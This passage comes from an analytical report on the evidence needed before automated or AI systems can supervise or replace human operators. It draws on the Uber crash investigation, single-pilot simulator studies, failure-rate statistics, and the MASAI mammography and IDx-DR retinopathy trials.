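On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An Uber test car, driving itself at about 43 miles an hour, hit and killed her. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

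| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay on emergency action began |
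| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a marked crossing. They had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, and had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

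No public authority had examined this software, so Uber in effect approved its own car. Arizona welcomed test cars but had no process for judging their safety, and the federal government invited companies to publish safety assessments but did not require them to.

The delay made sense only if the safety driver was watching, because she was supposed to handle any emergency during that second. Vasquez had a television programme streaming on her phone, and she looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

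Some months earlier Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. The company had no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine is nearly always right. The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

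In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Only the person supervising the car was therefore held criminally responsible, a pattern that scholars of accountability have tried to explain. Vasquez could not have changed the software's delay, its treatment of pedestrians or the number of people in the car.

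### What an approval depends on

In all four cases, somebody approved or accepted a machine based on assumptions about its use that turned out to be false. The Army assumed that an object on Patriot's screen was probably hostile, Boeing assumed that pilots would react at once, and Uber assumed that a lone driver would keep watching a road on which almost nothing happened. Testing the machine by itself could not have confirmed these assumptions, because they were about people and surroundings. Boeing did test its assumption on a pilot, and the result did not support it.

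More training is only a partial remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfaces can lead even highly trained users such as pilots to trust a machine too much. Hawley goes further, calling reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, an authority should ask how often a human check works, as it would for any other safety device.

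Uber had no outside examiner, the Nimrod's did not do the work, and the 737 MAX's lacked the staff and information to do it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that manufacturers should also have a safety team, separate from the designers, with the authority to influence the design. This would help with faults that an outsider finds too late, though the manufacturer would still employ the team.

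Inquiries are not always independent of the people who bought the system. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards are typically staffed by operators who would rather not implicate senior procurement officials, so they tend to avoid examining the design process. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. The ship's display did not show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height, so operators had to work it out by comparing altitude readings. An engineer at RCA, the system's developer, had pushed unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The 153-page official investigation report mentioned the captain more than 70 times and never mentioned RCA.

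Unlike that report, the British board on the Tornado and the reviewers of the 737 MAX examined design. Their findings are evidence against the conclusion a reader would draw from reports like that one, that people are the weak point and more automation is the cure.

Following up on evidence of faults was the easiest safeguard, yet it failed repeatedly. Before each of the fatal accidents involving Patriot and the Nimrod, and before the second 737 MAX crash, someone in authority had such evidence about a serious fault, but nobody withdrew or restricted the approval in time. An approval therefore needs a rule, written in advance, about what kind of incident suspends it and who decides.

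Sources disagree about when the checking should happen. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes certifying AI weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, because once a system is in the field "the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed". *Machine Failing* recommends that developers keep changing software in response to its users. Its example is the planning tool for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which struggled under a load it was not built for. The Air Force's own programmers repaired it within 12 hours, with advice from the people using it, and the repair would have taken longer if the tool had been certified only in a fixed version.

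An authority could combine the two proposals by requiring evidence before purchase and then setting limits within which the developer may change the software without seeking approval again. A planning tool could have wide limits, since its worst failure was an aircraft landing somewhere it was not wanted. Software that controls when a supervisor's alarm sounds should have much narrower limits.

### Does any of this apply to AI?

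One could fairly object that these inquiries offer little evidence about learned systems, which developers train on examples instead of programming each step. The Nimrod's fault was in its pipes and ducts. Patriot and MCAS ran on rules that programmers had written. Uber's car probably used machine learning to recognise objects, but the one-second delay was an ordinary programmed rule.

The findings about people and institutions apply to learned systems with little change. A tired driver watches a learned system no better than a programmed one, and a manufacturer has the same reasons to play down a hazard. Complacency may get worse as the machines improve, because a supervisor who sees one error a year has less practice at spotting errors than one who sees ten a day.

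The findings about faults apply less well to learned systems. MCAS did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong. Once investigators understood that, engineers could rewrite the rules and inspect the result. A learned system may have no single rule to correct, and retraining it may change its behaviour in situations it previously handled well. The Nimrod's engineers could list the places where fuel might meet a hot pipe, but nobody can list every situation that might make a learned system fail. Even a hazard log with every entry closed would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a learned system than for an aircraft like the Nimrod.

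Approval would then have to rely more on testing, and detecting rare errors takes a lot of testing. Patriot wrongly engaged friendly aircraft at a rate of one in 20,500 sorties. A common statistical rule is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that a new system was better than one in 20,500, testers would need about 61,500 sorties without a single error, 1.5 times as many as the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Simulation could provide that many trials, but it would have to reproduce whatever causes the errors, and simulations tend to leave out problems like radar interference and dead transponders. Testers would also have to repeat at least some of the work after the system was substantially retrained.

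Learned systems might also have prevented some of these accidents. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for a return to its base. A modern AI system with access to the airspace plan could have flagged, well within the minute, that the supposed missile was behaving like a returning aircraft. But the battery's data link was still in transit from the United States, so even a very good classifier would not have had the plan.

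## Aviation experiments on removing or replacing a pilot

Unlike accident investigators, researchers using a simulator can repeat a flight with a different crew. American and European teams have used simulators to study what happens when one of an airliner's two pilots leaves the cockpit or goes to sleep. Their results are some of the most direct evidence on how much a second qualified person contributes, but weaker evidence on whether a machine could replace that person, because the simulated cockpits had little or no new automation.

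### Why an airliner has two pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. The two share the work, check each other and take over from each other in an emergency.

On a normal flight, one pilot flies while the other watches the instruments and talks to air traffic control. If a warning sounds, one can work through the checklist while the other keeps the aircraft on course. They also catch each other's mistakes. For example, a pilot may read a new heading back to the controller correctly but enter a different one into the autopilot, and nobody may notice unless the other pilot is checking.

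The strongest evidence for a second pilot comes from cases in which one pilot becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data for 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airlines became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because accident records might omit lone pilots who felt faint and then recovered. Even so, a machine replacing the second pilot would have to be very reliable to match the airline record.

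Milder problems are much more common. In a survey of European pilots, the 4,161 who answered questions about incapacity reported noticing a colleague's "subtle incapacitation" about twice in every 1,000 flight hours on average. The survey did not define the term, and Rutten and colleagues assume the answers include severe tiredness.

### A pilot alone over the Atlantic

Airlines often carry extra pilots on long flights so that they can take turns sleeping. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using only two pilots, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. The industry calls this "extended minimum-crew operations". A later step would be to have only one pilot on board from take-off to landing.

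The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether flights with only one pilot at the controls could be as safe as today's. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). They then considered how 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, would differ on such flights.

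Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024, running two scenarios with each crew (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). The captain left the simulator and waited nearby. When the lone pilot pressed a call button, a researcher brought the captain back about two minutes later. The captain could not touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for the grogginess of someone who had just woken up.

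In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill as the aircraft passed Portugal, lost consciousness, seemed to improve and then had a heart attack. A doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Four of the nine lone pilots called the captain after one of the first two reports from the cabin, and the other five called only after the heart attack. Those who called early tended to have less work alone, but almost all the pilots said that on a real flight they would feel pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason.

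In the second scenario, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland. The lone pilots' median rating for mental workload was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 in the medical scenario. Individual ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. The crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed because of strong winds, and realised the mistake only when the captain led a joint review of the options.

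This illustrates what a second pilot is for but does not measure how much a second pilot helps. Every crew spent part of each scenario with one pilot alone, so the researchers could not compare the results with flights that had two pilots throughout the same emergencies. A normal crew might also have chosen Lisbon. Rutten and colleagues describe their results as qualitative and do not estimate how often such errors would occur.

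The experiment also revealed a conflict over authority. Captains said they would always want a part in the decision to divert, because they carry full responsibility for the flight. The lone pilots therefore had to choose between deciding without the captain and delaying the decision. One kept flying towards Iceland and away from the British airports to wait for the captain, despite an aircraft warning to land as soon as possible. The captains also found it hard to wait, and in 11 of the 18 runs they started helping before the 15 minutes were up.

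### Illness, sleep and cross-checks

The European researchers found no adequate substitute for a pilot's ability to notice that something is wrong with a colleague. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacity, in which detection took 90 seconds on average and ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes. They want any automatic detector to perform as well.

Cameras can measure how often a pilot blinks and how far the eyelids close, but they may be unreliable in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses. Pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors on their bodies. Software could watch for unusual control inputs, but a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods of the cruise. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes. If the pilot fell ill at a random moment, the next visit would be seven and a half minutes away on average, five times as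 long as a colleague took in the experiment. Cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Waking the other pilot also takes time. Research suggests that grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

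Software can cross-check some predictable tasks, and could probably have warned that Lisbon was closed. Several pilots in Munich asked for a system that would suggest airports based on the weather and the aircraft's condition. A check on whether a sick passenger justifies landing at all is harder to design. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no technical or procedural solution yet makes up for the loss of cross-checking, and that pilots who check their own work are prone to error.

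Toilet breaks are also an obstacle, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, and a pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours under the plan.

### The verdict on equivalent safety

Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety between the proposed flights and normal two-pilot operations "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not assess how well those systems would work. EASA also limits the conclusion to current cockpit designs.

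IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, quotes the finding to support its claim that automation cannot compensate for having only one pilot without compromising safety. That claim is stronger than the study's finding, and the federation has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots.

Supporters of the proposal can point out that regulators already let one pilot fly alone for a while. European guidance allows a tired pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while a colleague flies, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposal would leave one pilot alone for about three times as long as the nap. Rutten and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on how being alone in a cockpit for a long time affects a pilot, so regulators have no measured limit on how long a pilot can safely fly alone.

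Flying with one pilot for the whole journey would be much harder to justify. Rutten and colleagues reason that if the only pilot collapsed near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect this almost instantly and land by itself. An airliner with one pilot would therefore need to be able to fly without a pilot. Some small aircraft can already land automatically in an emergency, but an airliner would also have to cope with system failures, bad weather and busy airports. The pilot would be left to make decisions in unforeseen situations, after hours with little to do.

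### The NASA and FAA comparison

An earlier American experiment did compare different crew sizes. NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a Boeing 737-800 simulator, and NASA published the results in 2017. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, gives a detailed account. Thirty-six airline pilots formed 18 crews and flew between Denver and Albuquerque under three arrangements:

- two pilots on duty throughout
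- two pilots, one of whom rested during the cruise behind equipment that blocked out sights and sounds
- one pilot alone

The researchers also staged six kinds of failure, including a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved by itself. Kramer, one of the NASA researchers, notes that the study compared different groups of pilots. Some of the differences may therefore be due more to the pilots than to the arrangement.

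Every crew and every lone pilot landed safely. But lone pilots had a significantly higher workload after a failure, and they dropped tasks and left out steps. Crews of two used checklists more consistently and accurately, and kept more closely to the planned flight path. They could also draw on more experience, and one crew knew of a suitable airport that airlines seldom used. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and more with one pilot alone than with one resting. The researchers had not finished analysing the errors when they published.

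The safe landings partly support the view that a single pilot can cope. They do not show that single-pilot flying is as safe as flying with two pilots, because an airline needs emergencies to end well almost every time. Even 100 safe landings in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about three in 100 such emergencies would end badly.

Despite the landing results, the participants rated the safety of flying alone as unacceptable even when nothing failed, and many called it dangerous in their comments. Their opinions on letting one pilot rest varied widely, and some thought it could reduce fatigue. Pilots know the work well, but they were also rating an arrangement that could eliminate their jobs.

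NASA used an ordinary cockpit with no new technology to measure what the human pilots contributed. The Munich simulator was also a standard A350, and the researchers added mainly paper checklists. Both experiments therefore tested removing a pilot without putting much in that pilot's place. Neither team tried an AI system that could read checklists aloud, question a choice of airport and watch for errors, and such a system might have produced different results.

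In another NASA study, a person on the ground replaced the second pilot. *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft* reports that ground operators could step in and help with difficult diversions even if they had known very little about the flight beforehand, as long as they had suitable displays. This is encouraging for airlines that want one ground operator to cover several aircraft. But that arrangement replaces the second pilot with part of another qualified person's time, and the help depends on a secure and reliable link to the aircraft.

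### Test flights with a safety pilot

Software has also flown real aircraft. In May 2024, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights. The aircraft carries a safety pilot who can take over. Without this sensible precaution, the flights might never have taken place, but it limits the evidence they provide about whether software can replace a pilot.

Suppose a company makes 200 test flights and its safety pilots take control on four of them. All four might have ended in a crash if the pilot had done nothing, or the software might have recovered every time. The crash rate without a safety pilot could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2%. Engineers can narrow the range by replaying the four flights in a simulator from the moment the pilot intervened, but the estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

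A flight with no intervention is better evidence, though the safety pilot may still have contributed to it by advising against taking off in poor weather or asking the test team to skip a risky manoeuvre. During the flight, the safety pilot also acts as supervisor, watching the machine and staying ready to stop it. A successful test flight therefore shows that the software can fly the aircraft under supervision, but not whether anything could safely take over the supervision.

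### How well pilots keep watch

A safety pilot or a lone airline pilot is useful only while paying attention, so the human alternative also has to be tested. The second European experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue and boredom. Rutten and colleagues report that in 80% of the crews, pilots described high levels of fatigue while alone. Several thought they had briefly nodded off. Pilots were bored throughout, and they were at most comfortably busy.

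Fatigue did not produce a measurable drop in performance. Crews in which one pilot had just flown alone while the other rested handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not been separated. But there were few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. Pilots also said they had difficulty working as a crew again after the separation.

Two pilots together are not always alert either. In the European survey, many respondents said they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. People who have had such an experience may be more likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how common it is. Still, the replies suggest that a machine should be compared with real crews working through a long night, some of whom are struggling to stay awake.

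Automation can therefore be useful without removing anyone. A camera that detects closing eyelids could wake a drowsy pilot, with a colleague still there to handle any cases it misses. Those missed cases would make the camera a poor replacement for the colleague.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a manufacturer claimed that its automated co-pilot causes or fails to prevent fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours, testers would need about 30 million hours without an accident to be 95% confident in the claim. This follows from the 3/*n* rule applied to Patriot, which works for flight hours as well as sorties. If accidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3.

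A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 75 years to fly 30 million hours. A single accident in that time would raise the required total to about 47 million hours.

Testers can reduce the total by simulating pilot incapacity instead of waiting for it to happen. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacity among airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that is a rate per flight hour, a backup system that saved the aircraft nine times out of ten would reduce the resulting accidents to one per 10 million flight hours. The table gives the number of simulated cases testers would need, with no failures, to be 95% confident of meeting each target.

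| Target for accidents caused by incapacity | Ordinary flying needed, with no accidents | Share of cases the backup must save | Simulated cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 90% | About 30 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 99.9% | About 3,000 |

Running even 3,000 simulated cases is feasible, but the figures are valid only if the simulated cases resemble real ones. A volunteer who slumps on cue is easier to detect than a pilot who becomes confused after a small stroke and keeps pressing buttons. The table also covers only one hazard and omits the harm the system might do by taking control from a healthy pilot.

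By the same rule, the 51 recoveries by airline pilots in the 1980s show only that the second pilot would fail in fewer than about 6% of cases. The case for two pilots is stronger than that figure suggests, because airlines have flown with two for decades and nobody needs to predict how a new arrangement would work.

### Design assurance and learned software

Aviation authorities rely on design assurance as well as test flying, because the customary target for catastrophic system failures in an airliner is about one per billion flight hours, a rate too low to confirm by test flying alone. For design assurance, engineers write down what the system must do, trace each requirement to the part of the design that fulfils it, and test that part. They also work out what would happen if each component failed.

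Backup components can make very low failure rates credible without billions of hours of testing. If each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. This holds only if the failures are independent. Fog that blocks one laser altimeter will probably block another next to it, and two computers running the same program will contain the same programming errors.

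Design assurance is harder to apply to machine-learning software than to conventional software. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) cites a review of existing standards that found several gaps, including problems with tracing requirements and a lack of methods for checking training data.

Suppose the software is required never to recommend a closed airport. In conventional software, an inspector can read the lines of code that check for closures. Learned software may contain no such lines, so someone would first have to decide which kinds of closed airport are relevant, and the inspector would then have to check whether the training data contained enough of each.

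In this example, engineers could avoid the problem by letting the learned software suggest airports and using a few lines of ordinary code to reject closed ones. That works for rules that someone can state exactly, but it would not help decide whether the passenger was ill enough to divert.

Stroeve and colleagues propose assessing an AI component's safety, accountability and liability repeatedly during development, because its safety depends on the people and procedures around it. They test the method on a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. They exclude both systems that keep learning and generative AI, which includes the models most able to discuss an emergency with a pilot.

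EASA has issued initial guidance for particular uses of machine learning. It covers how developers should assure the software, how people will work with it and how to reduce the remaining risks. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms was still in research and development. There was therefore no record of everyday use to check the guidance against.

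EASA plans to build up such a record by introducing new cockpit technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, on flights that still have two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after the technology had proved its benefit. If airlines fitted the same system to 2,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, it would pass 30 million hours in less than four years. But the second pilot would still be there to correct the system's mistakes, so an absence of accidents would be weak evidence of how safe the system is without that pilot. Airlines would need to record each time the system missed a problem that a pilot caught, and each time it caught one that both pilots had missed.

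## Clinical trials of AI in a clinician's place

The NASA and Munich experiments removed a pilot and put almost nothing in the pilot's place. Medical researchers have gone further by giving AI part of a qualified person's job in working clinics. One trial followed more than 100,000 patients for two years to find out what the AI and the remaining people had missed.

### Replacing the second reader

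In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, because one reader may miss a small cancer. Radiologists are scarce, and most of the scans they read are normal. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled almost 106,000 women at four screening sites and randomly assigned each to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI.

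*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the scan before switching the marks on. Only radiologists could decide which women to recall for more tests. At least one radiologist read every scan, and the software replaced the second reader for about 92% of them.

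| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the clinics found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and women are then treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless.

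The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is true of the women in the trial, but may not hold for other women.

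Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Leaving chance aside, most of the other 65 were probably cancers that ordinary reading would have found at the next screening, or that would never have caused trouble. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many were of each kind. This uncertainty also affects the trial's most impressive figure, a rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity is the share of all the cancers that screening found (338 of 420 with AI, and 262 of 355 without), so finding harmless cancers also raises it.

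Hernström and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, one radiologist plus AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. The gain in MASAI was much larger, perhaps because its radiologists could see the software's scores and marks while reading.

MASAI took place in one region, with one brand of software and one make of mammography machine. Fourteen of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading scans. The software failed to process the scans of 342 women, so the clinics used ordinary double reading for them, which a programme without second readers could not have done.

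### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that reading with AI was not much worse than double reading. This required choosing in advance how much worse a result would be acceptable, then showing that the true result was unlikely to be worse than that.

The trial used a margin of 20%. Interval cancers were an estimated 0.88 times as common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI narrowly passed. A 20% rise would have meant about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened. Statistics can't determine whether halving the radiologists' work would justify that increase. A regulator approving a machine supervisor would have to choose a margin of this kind, and should do so before seeing the results.

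The trial needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. A trial a tenth of the size with the same ratio would have had a confidence interval of about 0.34 to 2.25, too wide to rule out a doubling of interval cancers. A small trial that finds "no significant difference" is therefore poor evidence that a machine is as good as a person.

A better overall result can also hide a change in whose cancers are missed. The AI group had more cancers found overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31, compared with 40 in the other group), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. This may be chance too, although Hernström and colleagues mention a smaller Spanish study with a similar pattern. If the difference were real, women with lobular cancer would be worse off under a system that was better for women in general, and a regulator who looked only at the total would not see this.

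### When two readers make the same mistakes

The value of a second reader depends on which cases that reader gets wrong. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers, and the clinic recalls a woman if either of them sees something suspicious. Out of 1,000 cancers, the first reader misses 200. If the second reader's errors are independent of the first's, the second misses 20% of those 200, so 40 cancers (4%) go undetected. If the second reader misses half of the 200, the figure is 100, or 10%. If both readers miss exactly the same cancers, all 200 go undetected, as many as with the first reader alone.

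In general, the share of cancers that both readers miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Testing each reader separately shows how often each one misses a cancer, but not how often both miss the same one. A hospital could therefore replace a human second reader with an equally accurate machine and miss more or fewer cancers than before. Researchers have to test the pair together, as MASAI did.

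Adding a second reader, however, increases false alarms. If two readers each wrongly flag 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent, 9.75% of healthy women will be flagged by at least one reader. Screening programmes hold consensus meetings to rule out some of these false alarms, which takes more of the radiologists' time.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* offers some evidence on how far AI and radiologists find the same cancers. It compares two versions of a mammography AI, the older of which appears to be the one used in MASAI. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. For the newer version the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%, so the update improved the software only on cancers that radiologists were already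 finding.

Some of the missed cancers were probably impossible to see. Radiologists in Switzerland re-examined the scans of 119 women with interval cancers and, even with hindsight, found no sign of cancer in 82 of the women (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*). The 45% figure is well above chance, because only about one scan in ten in MASAI was meant to get the top score, so the AI does seem to detect something that people miss. But a high score can only help a patient if a radiologist agrees that there is something to investigate.

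### Scans that nobody reads

In MASAI, software was not allowed to dismiss a scan by itself. The European Union has approved a product that can do so, ChestLink, which writes the reports for chest X-rays it classifies as normal (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*). Software of this kind handles the easy cases without a radiologist and leaves the difficult ones to people.

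Calling an X-ray normal is closer to a controller's clearance than to an abort, because if the software is wrong, the X-ray may not be checked again until the patient comes back with worse symptoms.

The mammography figures give a rough idea of the risk. A breast screening programme that used the older software and left every scan below the top score unread would have missed about 13% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. A sensible programme would leave only scans with much lower scores unread, which would miss fewer cancers but save less work.

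A hospital could measure how often the software misses something serious by having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it had cleared. If they found no serious misses in 3,000 X-rays, the hospital could be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that fewer than one in 1,000 had been cleared wrongly. The hospital would need to keep sampling after software updates, new X-ray machine purchases, or changes in its mix of patients.

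### Diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best when it starts early. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a specialist, whether the patient has more than mild damage and should see an eye doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The clinics' existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training.

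Certified photographers also took more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software identified 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, this sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%. Its specificity, the share of the other patients it correctly cleared, was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. It identified all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

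The software only narrowly exceeded the sensitivity target. Another 40 patients had no grade from the specialist centre. Under the deliberately harsh assumption that the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, judged by the same standard, found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The machine compares very well with these figures, but no ophthalmologists examined the patients in this trial for comparison, and Abràmoff created the system. A better argument for it is that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes checked as often as they should. For many of them, the alternative to the machine is no examination.

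The trial also showed how narrow the software's task was. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. The software was not meant to detect glaucoma, so it did not fail at its task, but an eye doctor checking for diabetic damage might well have noticed the enlarged cups. Human supervisors also do a good deal that is not in their job descriptions. For example, a firing range instructor who is there to check a trainee's radio calls will also notice if the trainee looks ill.

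On 11 April 2018, the FDA (2018), the American medicines and devices regulator, announced that it was permitting sales of IDx-DR. This was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency had authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. The authorisation covers people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It approves a product for a single decision about these patients, which is far narrower than what an ophthalmologist's licence permits.

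### Results outside the trial

The system is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026). Results since the trial have been mixed. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on which grading standard the researchers used, so any machine's score depends partly on how people define the disease.

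Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The system therefore gave a result for 63.4% of patients, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

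The American clinics had retaken poor photographs and used eye drops to widen the pupils of about a quarter of patients. The German researchers did neither, because they wanted to imitate screening with no eye doctor available. Many of their patients also had advanced disease, and some had already had laser treatment, so they were outside the group the FDA intended the software for. The comparison is unfair to the software in some ways, but a busy clinic may well use it under similar conditions.

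Results were missing more often for some groups of patients than for others. Among 63 patients whose left eye turned out to have severe retinopathy, staff failed to get a full set of photographs from 37%. Patients with cataracts or small pupils were also hard to photograph. A hospital that counted only the patients the machine had graded would leave out many of those who most needed a diagnosis. A machine that gives no result for some patients is safe only if a specialist can see those patients instead.

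When the software did give a grade, it matched the eye doctor's four-point grade in 54.2% of patients. It rated the disease too severe in 41.0% and too mild in 4.8%. These figures can't be compared with the American ones, which concerned a single yes-or-no decision. Hunfeld and colleagues consider overestimates harmless to the patient, but overestimates may still fill eye clinics with people who don't need to be there, and saving specialists' time is one of the main reasons for using the software.

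Hunfeld and colleagues also recorded how a medical student learned to take the photographs. The software rejected 46.9% of the student's patients on the first day and none by the fourth. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it rejected 18.8%. The process no longer involved a specialist, but the result still depended on a photographer with recent practice. If armed forces used machines as supervisors, they would probably need rules requiring recent practice for the people who set up the sensors.

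### Who is liable for the diagnosis

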